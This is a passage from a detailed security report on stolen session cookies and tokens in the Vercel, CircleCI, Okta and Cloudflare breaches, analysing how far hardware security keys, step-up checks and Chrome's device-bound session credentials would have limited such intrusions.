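The intruder read only variables that customers had not marked as "sensitive", but these could include database passwords because, as Trend Micro noted, the setting was off by default. Trend Micro also described these variables as unencrypted and attributed that to Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch. However, in the statement quoted in Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* (2026), Rauch said that Vercel encrypts all customer variables at rest, which fits Vercel's report that the intruder decrypted them. As at CircleCI,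 encryption at rest did not help because the intruder had reached a system that could decrypt the data.

Vercel first said the breach affected a "limited subset" of customers and later found a small number of additional compromised accounts, but has given no total. It found no tampering with the software packages it publishes, and closed the incident in October 2026. One customer, Andrey Zagoruiko, said OpenAI had warned him on 10 April, nine days before Vercel's announcement, that one of his API keys had leaked. He said he had kept the key only in Vercel. His report alone does not prove that Vercel's intruder leaked the key, let alone that Vercel knew of the breach by then.

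A seller using the name of the hacking group ShinyHunters offered what they claimed was Vercel's data and demanded $2 million. Google analyst Austin Larsen thought the seller was probably an impostor, according to ITPro's *Everything we know about the Vercel data breach so far*.

Thieves can resell keys for AI models because a key lets someone run the models at the owner's expense. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) reported in November that hackers had been collecting such keys for this purpose. The report came as three more companies that serve software developers disclosed breaches.

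### The reported infostealer infection at Context.ai

Context.ai did not explain in its April statement how the intruder got into its Amazon environment. The most often repeated explanation comes from Hudson Rock, which maintains a database of material stolen by infostealers. Its *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai* (2026) traces the breach to a Context.ai employee's computer, which the Lumma infostealer infected in February 2026. Browser records from the machine showed that the employee had searched for and downloaded cheating scripts for the game Roblox. The malware collected corporate credentials, including some for Google Workspace.

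The infection seems well supported, since Hudson Rock had records from the machine. Its connection to the break-in is less certain. The timing fits, because the infection was in February and the intrusion in March, and the employee had privileged access. But the intruder could have entered the Amazon environment with a credential from another source. The Hacker News (2026) wrote that the finding raised the possibility that the infection had led to the breach.

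Trend Micro went further and marked the infection as confirmed, listing Context.ai's bulletin among its sources, but the statement of 19 April mentions no infostealer. Trend Micro had already had to revise its account once, after first dating the compromise to June 2024 and calling the method unknown. The infection remains a probable cause until Context.ai or its investigators say which credential the intruder used.

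### How close each case comes to CircleCI

| Case | What the intruder used | Where it was | Was the victim's own laptop infected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CircleCI, December 2022 | A signed-in session | The engineer's laptop | Yes |
| Okta, January 2022 | A signed-in computer, under remote control | A support contractor's office systems | No infostealer reported, but the intruder controlled the contractor's machine |
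| Okta, September–October 2023 | A service account's password | An employee's personal Google account | Not reported; a personal device is one possible source |
| 1Password, BeyondTrust and Cloudflare, September–October 2023 | Signed-in sessions | Support files at Okta | No; all three traced the theft to Okta |
| Cloudflare, November 2023 | One service token and three service accounts | Among credentials exposed in the Okta breach | Not reported |
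| Context.ai, March 2026 | Not disclosed; possibly credentials taken by an infostealer | Possibly an employee's computer | Yes, according to Hudson Rock |
| Vercel, March–April 2026 | An OAuth token | Context.ai's Amazon environment | Not reported |

The Context.ai breach may be the closest match to the attack this report covers. If Hudson Rock is right, malware on one employee's computer led to a store of tokens belonging to the company's users, and the intruder then used one of those tokens against another organisation. But nobody has shown that the intruder replayed a stolen session to get into the Amazon environment. Trend Micro lists session tokens among what the malware took, but the intruder could also have used an ordinary password or cloud key.

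At both Vercel and CircleCI, an intruder used one employee's access to a developer platform to reach customers' environment variables, and the customers then had to replace the secrets themselves. Unlike at CircleCI, the token in the Vercel breach was on another company's server, so antivirus software on the Vercel employee's laptop would have had nothing to detect.

The hijackings at 1Password, BeyondTrust and Cloudflare resembled the one at CircleCI only in that the intruder replayed a session after its owner had signed in. The intruder got each of these sessions from a file in Okta's support system. BeyondTrust isolated and examined every system associated with its administrator and found no sign of compromise. A clean laptop therefore doesn't rule out a stolen session, and replacing the laptop would not have helped while the intruder could still read Okta's support files.

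In Okta's 2022 breach, by contrast, the attackers compromised a work computer but are not known to have replayed a session token. Cloudflare's second intrusion involved neither a compromised work computer nor a replayed token. It was more like what CircleCI's customers faced after the theft, because the intruder had credentials made for programs, which kept working until someone revoked them.

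## What hardware security keys prove, at sign-in and afterwards

A hardware security key is a device that answers a sign-in challenge using a private key that nobody can copy out of it. It is very good at keeping out someone who has stolen a password or tricked a user into reading out a code, but it did not stop the intruder at BeyondTrust, who replayed a session after the sign-in check was complete.

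### The exchange, step by step

Browsers and websites use hardware keys through WebAuthn, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) maintains. The first version dates from 2019. The third, W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), ratifies behaviour that browsers have shipped since 2024, according to PPC Land (2026).

Before the engineer can use a security key, she registers it with the identity provider. The security key generates a public and a private key for that site alone. The private key stays in the device, and the provider stores the public key with her account. The public key can check a signature but cannot make one, so a thief who copied the provider's public keys could not use them to sign in.

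When she signs in at nine in the morning, the exchange goes like this:

1. The identity provider sends her browser a challenge, a long random number that it has just generated.
2. Her browser combines the challenge with the address of the site that asked for it, and passes the result to the hardware key along with the site's domain.
3. The device looks for a private key that belongs to that domain. If it has none, it refuses.
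4. The device waits for her to touch it. Some devices also require a PIN or fingerprint.
5. The device signs the data, and the browser sends the signature back.
6. The identity provider checks the signature against her public key, and checks that the challenge and the address are the right ones.
7. The identity provider starts a session and sends her browser a cookie.

The random challenge makes old signatures useless, because each signature answers only the challenge it was made for. The private key never leaves the device, and W3C expects that even the device's owner will never see it. The touch shows that somebody is physically there. *Security Keys* (Lang, Czeskis and colleagues), Google's account of an earlier version of the protocol, also describes a counter that goes up with every signature. If the server receives a lower count than before, the device may have been cloned.

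Step 7 is the same as it is after a password and a code. W3C's example ends with the server doing what it would do after any successful sign-in, such as setting cookies.

### Why a relayed sign-in fails

A false sign-in page can relay a six-digit code because the code works wherever the engineer types it.

If the engineer signs in with a hardware key, the attacker can still forward the real challenge to her browser, but the browser gives the device the false page's domain. The device has no private key for that domain, so it produces no signature at step 3. Even if it did, the signature would cover the false address, and the identity provider would reject it at step 6. The attacker cannot correct the address afterwards without invalidating the signature. This protection does not depend on the engineer noticing that the address is wrong.

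This protection depends on the browser, because the hardware key cannot detect which site is open. W3C notes that the browser and the key enforce the restriction jointly. A phishing page cannot change which site the browser reports to the key, but malware that controls the browser might.

### Cloudflare's three passwords

The clearest test in practice came on 20 July 2022, when, Cloudflare (2022) reported, at least 76 of its employees received text messages within a minute, with a link to a copy of the company's Okta sign-in page. The attacker had registered the page's address less than 40 minutes earlier, too recently for Cloudflare's monitoring to detect it. The page immediately sent each password to the attacker through the messaging service Telegram, then asked for a one-time code, which the attacker could have used before it expired.

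Three employees entered their passwords. The attacker tried the passwords on the real sign-in page but got no further, because Cloudflare required a hardware key for every application and did not use one-time codes. Cloudflare's logs recorded sign-in attempts that had the correct password but failed at the hardware key check. The company reset the employees' passwords and active sessions and scanned their devices.

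Twilio, a communications company, was breached in a very similar attack at about the same time. The comparison suggests that the keys protected Cloudflare, but Cloudflare does not say which second factor Twilio used. Cloudflare also sells several of the products it credits in the post. Its claim about the keys is still more convincing than most such claims, because the attacker had the right passwords and tried to use them.

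Anyone who got past the same phishing page's request for a code would have received an installer for AnyDesk, a program for controlling a computer remotely. Cloudflare says that none of its employees got that far, and that its security software would have blocked the installation. If an employee had installed the program, the attacker could have used a computer that was already signed in, without having to defeat the key.

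### Google's figures

Lang and colleagues describe a much larger deployment, to more than 50,000 Google employees over two years, with support records from 2014 and 2015. In the period studied, 3 per cent of sign-ins with one-time codes failed, while none of those with hardware keys did. Signing in was also faster, and Google's support staff estimated that the change saved them thousands of hours a year. These are good reasons to issue keys, but they are not evidence about attacks. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that the security benefit is hard to quantify because it consists of incidents that did not happen.

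According to KrebsOnSecurity's *Google* (2018), attackers had not successfully phished any of the company's more than 85,000 employees on their work accounts since early 2017, when Google began requiring security keys. The spokesperson made a narrower claim, that Google had had "no reported or confirmed account takeovers". An attacker who replayed an employee's session undetected might not have been counted.

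Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues tried to measure the protection directly in *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (2019). They matched Google's sign-in records from February to May 2018 with lists of accounts that bots, phishers and targeted attackers had gone after. For each attempt, they looked at which extra check Google had required and whether the attacker had passed it. The table gives some of their results, with 95 per cent margins of error.

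| Extra check | Phishing attempts blocked | Targeted attempts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware security key | 100% ± 28 | 2 out of 2 |
| Prompt on the user's phone | 99% ± 1 | 90% ± 9 |
| Code by text message | 96% ± 1 | 76% ± 6 |
| Code from an authenticator app | 94% ± 7 | Too few cases |
| Phone number already on the account | 26% ± 1 | 50% ± 20 |
| Location of last sign-in | 10% ± 2 | Too few cases |

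The perfect score for hardware keys is based on very few cases. A 28-point margin of error implies about a dozen phishing attempts, and the sample contained only two targeted attacks on accounts with keys. Google's public summary, *New research* (2019), reports that "zero users that exclusively use security keys" fell victim to targeted phishing during the investigation. That is true, but a reader who does not know there were only two such attacks would probably take it as stronger evidence than it is.

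All these figures predate 2025, and attackers' tools have changed since. The best reason to trust hardware keys against phishing is their design, because the protection does not depend on how convincing the fake page is. The field evidence is consistent with the design but could not by itself establish a 100 per cent success rate.

Doerfler and colleagues found hijackers by looking through sign-in attempts, a limit that matters more here than the study's sample size. An intruder with a copied cookie makes no sign-in attempt, so they could not have counted a theft like the one at CircleCI.

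### Would a hardware key have stopped the CircleCI intruder?

It is easy to read about the CircleCI intrusion and conclude that the company should have issued hardware keys. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. CircleCI could have required a hardware key for the engineer's sign-in.
2. Nobody can sign in to an account that requires a key without using that key.
3. The intruder could not use the engineer's key.
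4. The intruder had to sign in as the engineer to reach the production systems.

The first premise is reasonable, although CircleCI has not said whether it already had such a rule. The second is well supported, as long as the account has no weaker way to sign in. The third is likely because the intruder used the session remotely, but malware on the laptop might have been able to reach a key left in the USB port.

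The argument fails at the fourth premise. The malware took the cookie the engineer received at the end of her sign-in. Replacing her sign-in code with a hardware key would have changed steps 1 to 6 of the exchange but left the cookie from step 7 as easy to copy as before. The BeyondTrust case is direct evidence of this, because the sign-in there used FIDO2.

Without a hardware key, an intruder with the engineer's saved password and a way to get sign-in codes could sign in again whenever a stolen session expired. Requiring a hardware key prevents this, so the intruder has to rely on sessions the malware can copy.

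Lang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of attack. In session duplication, the attacker steals something that opens the account from any computer at any time. In session riding, the attacker can act only while the user is active at her own computer. They write that hardware keys make both much more difficult, but this overstates the protection against duplication when malware is on the laptop. They also write that such malware can "freely help itself to cookies", and a copied cookie opens the account from anywhere until it expires, so the key limits the intruder only after that.

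### A touch for each production token

A hardware key can do more if the service requires it again after sign-in. Step-up authentication, which CircleCI added for production access after the intrusion, moves the check from the start of the session to the action that could cause the damage. A Google spokesperson said in 2018 that employees might have to use their keys again, depending on how sensitive the application was and how risky the user seemed at that moment. Lang and colleagues suggest requiring a touch of the key for any transaction above $1,000.

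At CircleCI, the obvious action to protect was creating a production access token. Suppose the engineer asks for a token that will open one database for an hour. The server records her request, generates a new challenge for it and sends the challenge to her browser. She touches her key to sign the challenge. The server checks the signature, issues the token described in its record, and discards the challenge.

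The server has to link each challenge to a specific request, because the signature covers a random number and a web address but not which database the engineer wants to use or for how many hours. If the server treats a touch as general proof that she is present and allows any action for the next fifteen minutes, an intruder who shares her session gets the same fifteen minutes. The server can limit each touch to one token by accepting each challenge only once and only for one recorded request.

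An intruder with a **one-off copy** of the engineer's session cookie loads it on a computer in another country and asks for a production token. The server sends a challenge, which the intruder cannot answer because the engineer's key is in her laptop or her pocket. Sending her a phishing page that relays the challenge fails for the same reason as before. The intruder cannot create a token, but can still read anything that the session opens without a touch of the key.

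This could have stopped the CircleCI intrusion if the intruder used the copied session to generate a new token, as CircleCI's account implies but does not state. It would not have helped if the malware had also found a working production token on the laptop.

Stealing more cookies does not get the intruder a token, because each new cookie has the same limitation as the first. But the malware still on the laptop can wait for the engineer to create a token for her own work and then copy it. It may also be able to relay a challenge from the intruder's computer to the engineer's hardware key. The key relies on the laptop's software to report the site's address, so malware with enough control can report the correct one and then needs only for the engineer to touch the key.

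**Operating through the laptop.** The intruder requests a token from the engineer's own laptop, but the request needs a touch on her security key. At three in the morning nobody touches the key, and the request times out. When she later requests a token herself, the malware replaces her request with one for the database of customers' secrets, while her screen still shows her original request. She touches the key, and the server issues the intruder's token. She sees an error message, tries again, and gets her own token after a second touch.

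The touch rule still limits the intruder to at most one new token per touch, whereas a cookie alone would let them create any number at any hour. An engineer who needs two tokens a day gives the malware few opportunities. The server's log would also contain a token that she doesn't remember requesting. She is probably the only person who could recognise it as wrong, so the service should notify her of each new token, preferably on another device. An automatic email of this kind exposed the intruder at 1Password.

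The rule covers only one point of entry. Once inside CircleCI's production systems, the intruder took encryption keys from a running process, and requiring a security key touch at the laptop could not have blocked that step.

### What a touch can't show

The substituted request works because a basic hardware key has no screen. W3C defines a touch as a test with a yes-or-no result, but consent as agreement to what the user is being asked, which includes reading and understanding the prompt. The engineer reads the prompt on the laptop, which the intruder controls. Lang and colleagues accept that without a trusted display, an attacker can alter the details of a transaction, though the attacker still needs a touch. The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost heavily in 2025 through the same gap between what people see and what they approve, when its signers approved a transfer that the compromised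 Safe{Wallet} website had disguised.

One answer is to show the request on a second device. WebAuthn allows a phone to serve as the key, and in W3C's example the phone displays the account and the site that is asking. That would expose a request for the wrong site but not a request for the wrong database at the right site, so the service would need its own app to show which token the engineer was about to create. The attacker would then have to deceive her on both devices. Alternatively, a colleague could approve the request from a different laptop, which takes longer but does not rely on any display that the first laptop controls.

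Leaving a security key plugged in also helps malware that is waiting to use it. Most Google employees in the deployment that Lang and colleagues studied received a tiny key meant to stay in the USB port permanently. This is probably one reason sign-ins became faster, and it doesn't weaken the protection against phishing pages. But it keeps the key connected, so malware can use it as soon as the user touches it. One manufacturer made a key that worked for only a short time after being plugged in, so the user had to reinsert it for every operation. This shortens the time in which malware can make a request, but it doesn't help if the malware acts when the user inserts the key.

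Repeated prompts create a different problem. Google designed its keys partly to be "fast, easy, and 'brainless'" to use. That suits a sign-in, where the device checks the address and the user has nothing to decide, but works much less well for an approval, where the user does have to decide. An engineer who touches her key thirty times a day will probably touch it again without reading the screen, and an extra prompt after an error message will look like an ordinary glitch.

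The results from Doerfler and colleagues give some idea of how much detailed prompts can help. Google's phone prompts showed the device type, operating system and location of the person trying to sign in. Phishers got past 1 per cent of these prompts and 4 per cent of text-message codes, which came with no such details. Doerfler and colleagues think the extra information may explain the difference, but also note that text-message codes stay valid for longer. In targeted attacks, attackers still got past about one prompt in ten. People sometimes approve a request even when the details on the screen give them reason to be suspicious.

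The practical response is to ask for a touch rarely. If the engineer has to touch her key to open every internal page, she will soon do it without thinking. If she touches it only once in the morning and when she creates a production token, she is more likely to notice an unexpected request, and malware has fewer touches to exploit. A company that adds prompts everywhere may end up less safe than one that requires a touch for only three or four actions.

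### Lost keys and weaker ways in

People lose keys and leave them at home, so most services offer another way to sign in. Doerfler and colleagues found that people with two-factor authentication completed only 67 per cent of hardware-key checks, even on familiar devices or networks. Almost nobody who tried the key failed, so the others had skipped the check or given up. A service that wants to keep those users needs an alternative, which an attacker can then target. As the table shows, asking for the location of the last sign-in stopped only 10 per cent of phishing attempts. If an account accepts either a hardware key or an easily guessed answer, the key adds little protection because an attacker can choose to guess the answer.

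Google tried to limit this by choosing the strongest check that the real owner should be able to pass, and by not offering a weaker kind to anyone who failed it. An employer can be stricter than a public email service because it knows its staff. Google gave each employee about two keys on average, one for each computer, so losing one did not have to lock anyone out. W3C describes an employer that mails a preconfigured key to a new worker and sends the temporary PIN separately. In 2022, an attacker who had three correct passwords for Cloudflare accounts had no easier check to try, because Cloudflare did not accept one-time codes.

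Some passkeys have a similar weakness. WebAuthn also covers private keys that a user's software copies between her devices through a cloud account. These resist phishing pages just as well, but an intruder who takes over the cloud account may be able to obtain the private key. In Okta's 2023 breach, a work password had been saved in an employee's personal Google account, and a synced passkey could plausibly end up in one too. WebAuthn lets the server check whether a private key can be backed up in this way, so an employer can reject such keys for engineers with production access.

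Services also need to protect the registration of new keys. In W3C's example, a signed-in user can register a new key and complete the process by touching that key. Unless the service adds its own check, an intruder with a copied session could therefore register their own $20 key and sign in with it long after the stolen session had expired. The intruder at 1Password tried something similar by connecting a second identity provider. A service can prevent intruders from adding keys by first requiring a touch on one of the engineer's existing keys. It can send anyone who has lost all their keys to a person who can check their identity.

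## Binding a session to the device where it began

A hardware security key protects the sign-in, but the session cookie issued afterward works on any computer. Device binding ties the session to a private key on the laptop where it began, stored in a chip that does not release it. The service repeatedly requires proof of the key, so a cookie copied to another machine soon stops working.

Browser engineers had tried to bind sessions to devices before, with little success. The technique became widely available only in 2026, when Google shipped Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) in Chrome.

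### Three weaker protections

Some common defences resemble device binding but can leave a copied cookie usable on another device. For example, browsers can encrypt the cookies they save on disk. Chrome's App-Bound Encryption is meant to stop other programs from decrypting these cookies, but Chrome itself still has to decrypt a cookie to send it.

In 2026, an infostealer defeated this encryption by recovering the key through a running browser, and then took cookies and passwords, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fake Claude Code Page Pushes PowerShell Stealer at Devs* (2026). Its makers targeted software developers with fake installation pages for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The malware relied on a part of Chrome that Google had introduced in January, and the security company Ontinue found that the makers had built the malware within 60 days of that release.

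After its 2023 support breach, Okta chose a different defence, which checks the network a request comes from. An autonomous system number (ASN) identifies that network, such as an internet provider's or a hosting company's. Winterford explains in *Protecting Administrative Sessions in Okta* that Okta records the ASN when an administrator signs in and revokes the session if a later request comes from a different network. More than 9,000 customer organisations adopted the check within three months, and Okta then turned it on by default.

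The check applies to Okta's API as well as its web pages, so it would probably have caught the intruder at BeyondTrust, who used the API from Malaysia, and perhaps the one at CircleCI.

However, an intruder who gets an address on the engineer's own network passes the check. Okta offers a stricter version that compares exact network addresses, but computers in the same office often share an address. text/plain's *Protecting Auth Tokens* (2023) points out that honest users also change networks, for example when they take a laptop from the office to a coffee shop. They have to sign in again after each change.

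An employer can also check that a computer is company-managed, for example by looking for a company-installed certificate. If the service checks only at sign-in, an intruder with a copied cookie avoids the check. If it checks every request, the intruder's own computer should fail, although text/plain warns that such systems aren't always easy to deploy. A managed-device check may accept any company laptop, while device binding accepts only the one that started the session. DBSC doesn't show who owns that laptop or whether it has malware, so an employer may want both.

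### Why earlier attempts failed

Google's earlier attempt, Channel ID, gave each computer a key and had the browser prove possession of it while setting up TLS, the encryption that protects web traffic. Cookies issued to that computer would then work only with its key. A former Google engineer who worked on the project recalls in Calif's *A history of device bound cookies* that faulty TLS set-ups kept changing computers' identities, so Google's servers wrongly flagged legitimate sessions as stolen. The engineer never found a confirmed theft of a Google employee's cookies, either because none happened in that period or because the false alarms hid them.

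Token Binding, a set of internet standards finished in 2018, also relied on TLS. Delitz (2025) writes in *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) explained* that this caused difficulty because large websites often end the encrypted connection at a separate machine that distributes traffic to the application servers behind it, and every machine in between has to pass on the binding information correctly. Weeden and Ho, in a white paper for the FIDO Alliance, the industry group that promotes passkeys, add that websites had to change both their applications and their TLS software. Few browsers adopted Token Binding, and Microsoft decided to remove it from Edge starting with version 130.

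DBSC uses ordinary web requests instead, so a site can adopt it without changing its TLS software. Some W3C reviewers objected to having the browser start each session renewal. In the discussion of Chrome's launch notice, Chromestatus's *Intent to Ship* (2026), Jeffrey Yasskin summarised their concern that a system tailored to Google's current partners would be easy for those partners to adopt but harder to change later. Google's Arnar Birgisson answered that letting the server start renewals would mean a great deal of extra work for sites built on other people's software. Token Binding's history supports Google's position, since a standard can't protect many sessions if few sites can deploy it.

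### Signed requests for OAuth tokens

Programs that hold OAuth tokens can also prove possession of a key. In Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), the program creates a key pair and signs a proof when it first receives its tokens. The server that issues the tokens ties them to the public key. The program then attaches a signed proof to every API request, and the service checks the proof along with the token. Weeden and Ho stress that the program should also have to sign when it uses a refresh token, because these tokens often last a long time.

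Mutual TLS gives similar protection with a certificate. The program presents the certificate when it opens a connection, and the token works only with that certificate. Mutual TLS suits servers better than mobile apps. Some countries' open banking rules already require one of the two methods.

These methods might have helped against the theft at Context.ai, but only if Google had refused any token that came without proof that the sender held the private key, and Context.ai had kept its private keys in hardware that does not release them. An intruder who found the keys stored beside the tokens could have copied both. Even with the keys in hardware, an intruder inside Context.ai's cloud environment might still have been able to use them there.

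### How DBSC renews a session

The rules for DBSC are in W3C's *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025), which is still a draft. A developer guide by Rubery, *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)*, shows what a website has to add. If the build service supported DBSC, the engineer's session would go like this:

1. She signs in with her password and second factor. The service sends an ordinary cookie, which lasts 30 days in Rubery's example, along with an offer to bind the session.
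2. Chrome creates a new key pair in the laptop's security chip. On Windows this is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), and on a Mac it is the Secure Enclave. The private key stays in the chip.
3. Chrome sends the service the public key, with a signature made by the private key.
4. The service stores the public key with her session and replaces the 30-day cookie with one that lasts 10 minutes.
5. When that cookie expires, Chrome holds back her next request and asks the service for a new one.
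6. The service sends a challenge, and the chip signs it.
7. The service checks the signature against the stored public key and issues another 10-minute cookie. Chrome then sends the request it was holding.

The last three steps repeat for as long as the session lasts, and the engineer normally notices nothing. Unlike a hardware security key, the chip signs without requiring a touch. W3C describes WebAuthn and DBSC as complementary, because WebAuthn secures the sign-in and DBSC secures the session that follows. Each session gets its own key, so websites can't use the keys to track her from one site to another.

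DBSC signs only at each renewal and relies on a cookie for the ten minutes in between. Signing every request, as DPoP does, would be safer because the cookie is still a bearer token, but Birgisson and Monsen (2023), in *Device-Bound Session Credentials*, describe protected keys as slow and limited in supply. Other programs on the laptop also use the TPM, and too many renewals may exceed the number of signatures it allows.

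The service has to enforce the ten-minute limit itself. A browser deletes a cookie at its expiry time, but an intruder's software can ignore that time and keep using the copied cookie for as long as the service accepts it.

### A cookie copied five minutes before it expires

Suppose Chrome last renewed the engineer's cookie at 9:15, and malware copies it at 9:20, as in the first section's timeline.

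| Time | On the engineer's laptop | On the intruder's computer |
|---|---|---|
| 9:15 | The chip signs a challenge, and Chrome receives a cookie that is valid until 9:25 | Nothing |
| 9:20 | Malware copies the cookie | The copy arrives |
| 9:22 | She reads a build log | The intruder loads the copy and opens the dashboard |
| 9:25 | The cookie expires; at her next click, the chip signs a new challenge and Chrome receives another cookie | The copy stops working, and the intruder cannot sign the challenge |
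| 9:30 | She carries on working | The service refuses the intruder's requests |

The intruder in the first section waited until 9:30 to use the cookie, which would now be too late. An intruder who is ready at 9:20 still has five minutes, long enough for a program to do a lot. If the engineer can create a production token without another check, so can the intruder, and the token may outlast the cookie by days. Requiring her to touch her hardware key for each new token would stop the intruder from creating one.

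A site might try to shorten the five minutes by cancelling the old cookie whenever Chrome gets a new one. Scott Helme tried something similar at Report URI, a web security service, and it logged out legitimate users. Helme's *Everything I learned shipping Device Bound Session Credentials* describes a renewal that took 1.2 seconds, during which the browser sent another request with the old cookie. The server treated that cookie as stolen and ended the session. Report URI now accepts the previous cookie until its original expiry time, so an early renewal does not shut out a thief any sooner.

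### One theft, repeated theft and control of the laptop

DBSC works best against a one-off copy of a cookie. The intruder gets a few minutes of access instead of days or weeks, and the copy is worth little to criminals who sell stolen sessions, since it will probably expire before a buyer can use it. A bound cookie also stops working soon after antivirus software removes the malware. Google's *Fighting cookie theft using device bound sessions*, the company's first announcement of the project, noted that ordinary stolen cookies keep working even after the malware is gone.

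The thefts from Okta's support files would have been an even better test of device binding. A HAR file can contain a cookie but not the private key stored in the administrator's laptop, and the victims found no malware that could have used the key on the laptop itself. The intruder at BeyondTrust acted within 30 minutes of the upload. A 10-minute cookie might have expired by then, and even a faster intruder would have had only minutes to use it.

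How much DBSC would likely have helped CircleCI depends on how the intruder kept access from Monday to Thursday. If the intruder used one long-lived cookie throughout, DBSC would have ended that access on the first day. But if the intruder needed the cookie only to create a production token on Monday, a few minutes of access could have been enough.

**Repeat theft** is much harder to stop. The malware can copy each new 10-minute cookie and send it to the intruder, who then has nearly continuous access from another computer. Weeden and Ho warn that malware inside the browser can read the short-lived cookies as easily as ordinary ones. According to W3C, any program running as the user can probably also request signatures from the chip, though it can't extract the key.

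DBSC still makes this attack harder. The malware has to keep running and sending data, which gives security software more chances to notice it. If someone removes the malware or switches off the laptop, the intruder loses the session within minutes.

If an intruder operates through the laptop itself, the browser renews the cookie as usual, and W3C lists this among the attacks that DBSC does not prevent. The designers hope that malware forced to act on the victim's own machine will be easier to detect. That is reasonable, but CircleCI's antivirus software missed the malware on its engineer's laptop, so an employer should not rely on detection.

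DBSC doesn't stop phishing pages that relay a sign-in, either. In that attack, the session begins on the attacker's machine, so the service may bind it to a key held there. An employer still needs hardware security keys to stop this kind of phishing.

### When the intruder binds the session first

Binding is reliable only if the laptop is free of malware when the session begins. If malware already controls the browser, it can register a key the attacker made. The service then accepts the session as validly bound, and the attacker can renew it from anywhere. Malware could also copy the original 30-day cookie in the short time before Chrome completes the registration. A service therefore has to stop accepting that cookie as soon as the binding is in place, or the thief may keep access for a month.

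Single sign-on makes this problem worse. Suppose the engineer signed in to her identity provider on Monday, when the laptop was clean, and the identity provider bound that session to the chip. On Tuesday, malware infects the laptop. It requests a session from the build service, which redirects it to the identity provider. Monday's session is still active there, so the malware does not need her password. It then registers its own key with the build service and sends that key to the intruder. Monday's session is still bound to her laptop, but the intruder now has a separate session at the build service and can renew it from another country.

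W3C proposes that the application reuse the key from the identity provider's session. The build service would receive a fingerprint of that key and accept no other, so it would reject a key made by malware. Both the identity provider and the build service have to support this, and in April 2026 Ackerman and colleagues still listed it as future work.

An intruder who copies an identity provider cookie can use it to open a session at an application that issues ordinary cookies, and may keep that session for days even if the copied cookie lasts only five minutes. Binding the identity provider's session helps, but the applications that hold source code and production secrets need the same protection.

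### Sessions that quietly lose their binding

A site that adopts DBSC normally keeps accepting ordinary cookies from browsers that don't support it, because refusing them would lock those users out. This makes DBSC easy to introduce, but it also means an error can remove the protection while the site still appears to work.

Helme found such an error at Report URI soon after launch. The server stored the binding in the same record as the rest of the user's session. Just after sign-in, Chrome registered its key while loading the account page, and the page request then overwrote the new record with an older copy, deleting the binding. The logs showed a successful registration, but the server found no key and treated the session as an ordinary one. Helme fixed this by storing bindings separately.

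Binding failed for another reason when users signed in through SAML, a common single sign-on system. Because the identity provider had started the chain of requests, Chrome treated the registration as coming from another site and left out the session cookie. The server rejected the registration, and Chrome did not try again. The user was signed in, but with an ordinary, unbound cookie. Report URI now waits until the user loads the next page before offering to bind the session. Engineers at many companies sign in through SAML, so a developer platform should test those sign-ins before claiming that DBSC protects them.

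Laptops without secure key storage also keep ordinary cookies. Ackerman and colleagues say Google is considering software keys for these machines, although malware with enough access might copy them. Helme refused to support software keys at Report URI for this reason. DBSC doesn't send the service proof that a hardware chip made the key, so the service can't easily tell hardware keys from software keys. Weeden and Ho mention a proposed extension for businesses that would supply this proof.

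Even a suitable laptop can fail to renew a cookie, for example when the TPM is busy or the site's renewal address is down. If the site also issued a long-lived backup cookie, Chrome sends the request with that cookie instead. Rubery recommends a backup for reliability, but says the site should still require the short-lived cookie for sensitive operations. Malware can steal the backup too, so if that cookie alone gives access to customers' secrets, the binding protects very little.

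Weeden and Ho advise businesses to choose software that can strictly require DBSC where the risk justifies it. An employer could then accept ordinary cookies for the staff canteen menu but refuse them for production systems. Engineers would need a supported browser and a working chip to reach production, which is a reasonable condition for the few people who have that access. The rule would not protect the credentials that command-line tools keep outside the browser.

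### Where engineers can use it

Google's posts differ on which version of Chrome introduced DBSC. Rubery's *Device Bound Session Credentials now available on Windows* names Chrome 145, while Ackerman and colleagues announced on 9 April 2026 that it was publicly available in Chrome 146. Google's *Chrome Enterprise and Education release notes* (2026) explain the difference by describing a gradual release on Windows that began with Chrome 145. On Macs, the release began with Chrome 147, which came out around the time of the April announcement, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Chrome Rolls Out Protection Against Infostealers Targeting Session Cookies*.

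Microsoft (2026) lists DBSC among the new features of Edge 147, released on the same day as Google's announcement. Microsoft's release notes are better evidence about Edge than Helme's *Introducing dbsc.dev*, which calls Chrome the only browser with support. Delitz, who writes for a company that sells sign-in software, checked the main browsers on 3 October 2026. The table combines his findings with the browser makers' notes.

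| Browser | DBSC support |
|---|---|
| Chrome on Windows | Available on computers with a TPM |
| Chrome on macOS | Arriving gradually since version 147 |
| Chrome on Linux | None for ordinary users; tests with software keys only |
| Edge | Listed in version 147, without naming the operating systems |
| Safari | None announced |
| Firefox | None; Mozilla's position on the proposal is negative |

The Mac release matters because the malware at CircleCI came in a Mac disk image. A Mac with the latest Chrome still may not have DBSC switched on. Helme found in *Device Bound Session Credentials lands in Chrome on macOS* that the feature was off by default on macOS and that Google was enabling it remotely in stages. Google had put his Mac in a control group, a set of users who go without a feature for comparison, so Chrome ignored the website's offer to bind the session and reported no error.

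Websites also have to support DBSC, and Google did so first for its own accounts. On 28 May 2026, Google announced in *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* that DBSC was on by default for Workspace and personal accounts in Chrome on Windows. Workspace administrators can't switch it off, but their audit logs show when it binds a session. Delitz reports that Google's requirements for Workspace still specified Windows in October. An engineer's Google session on a Mac may therefore be unbound, even if her browser can bind sessions at other sites.

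Okta took part in the DBSC trials and also has a separate system. Its *Device-Bound Single Sign-On* describes a hardware-protected session that the browsers and apps on one computer can share. This is still an early-access feature that customers must turn on. According to *Configure Device-Bound SSO for macOS*, a Mac needs macOS 14 or later, a Secure Enclave, Okta's own app and a certificate. On Windows, the bound session begins when the user opens an application whose rules require a registered device, according to *Configure Device-Bound SSO for Windows*. Administrators should therefore apply such a rule to whatever people open first in the morning, because otherwise an engineer may work for hours in an unbound session.

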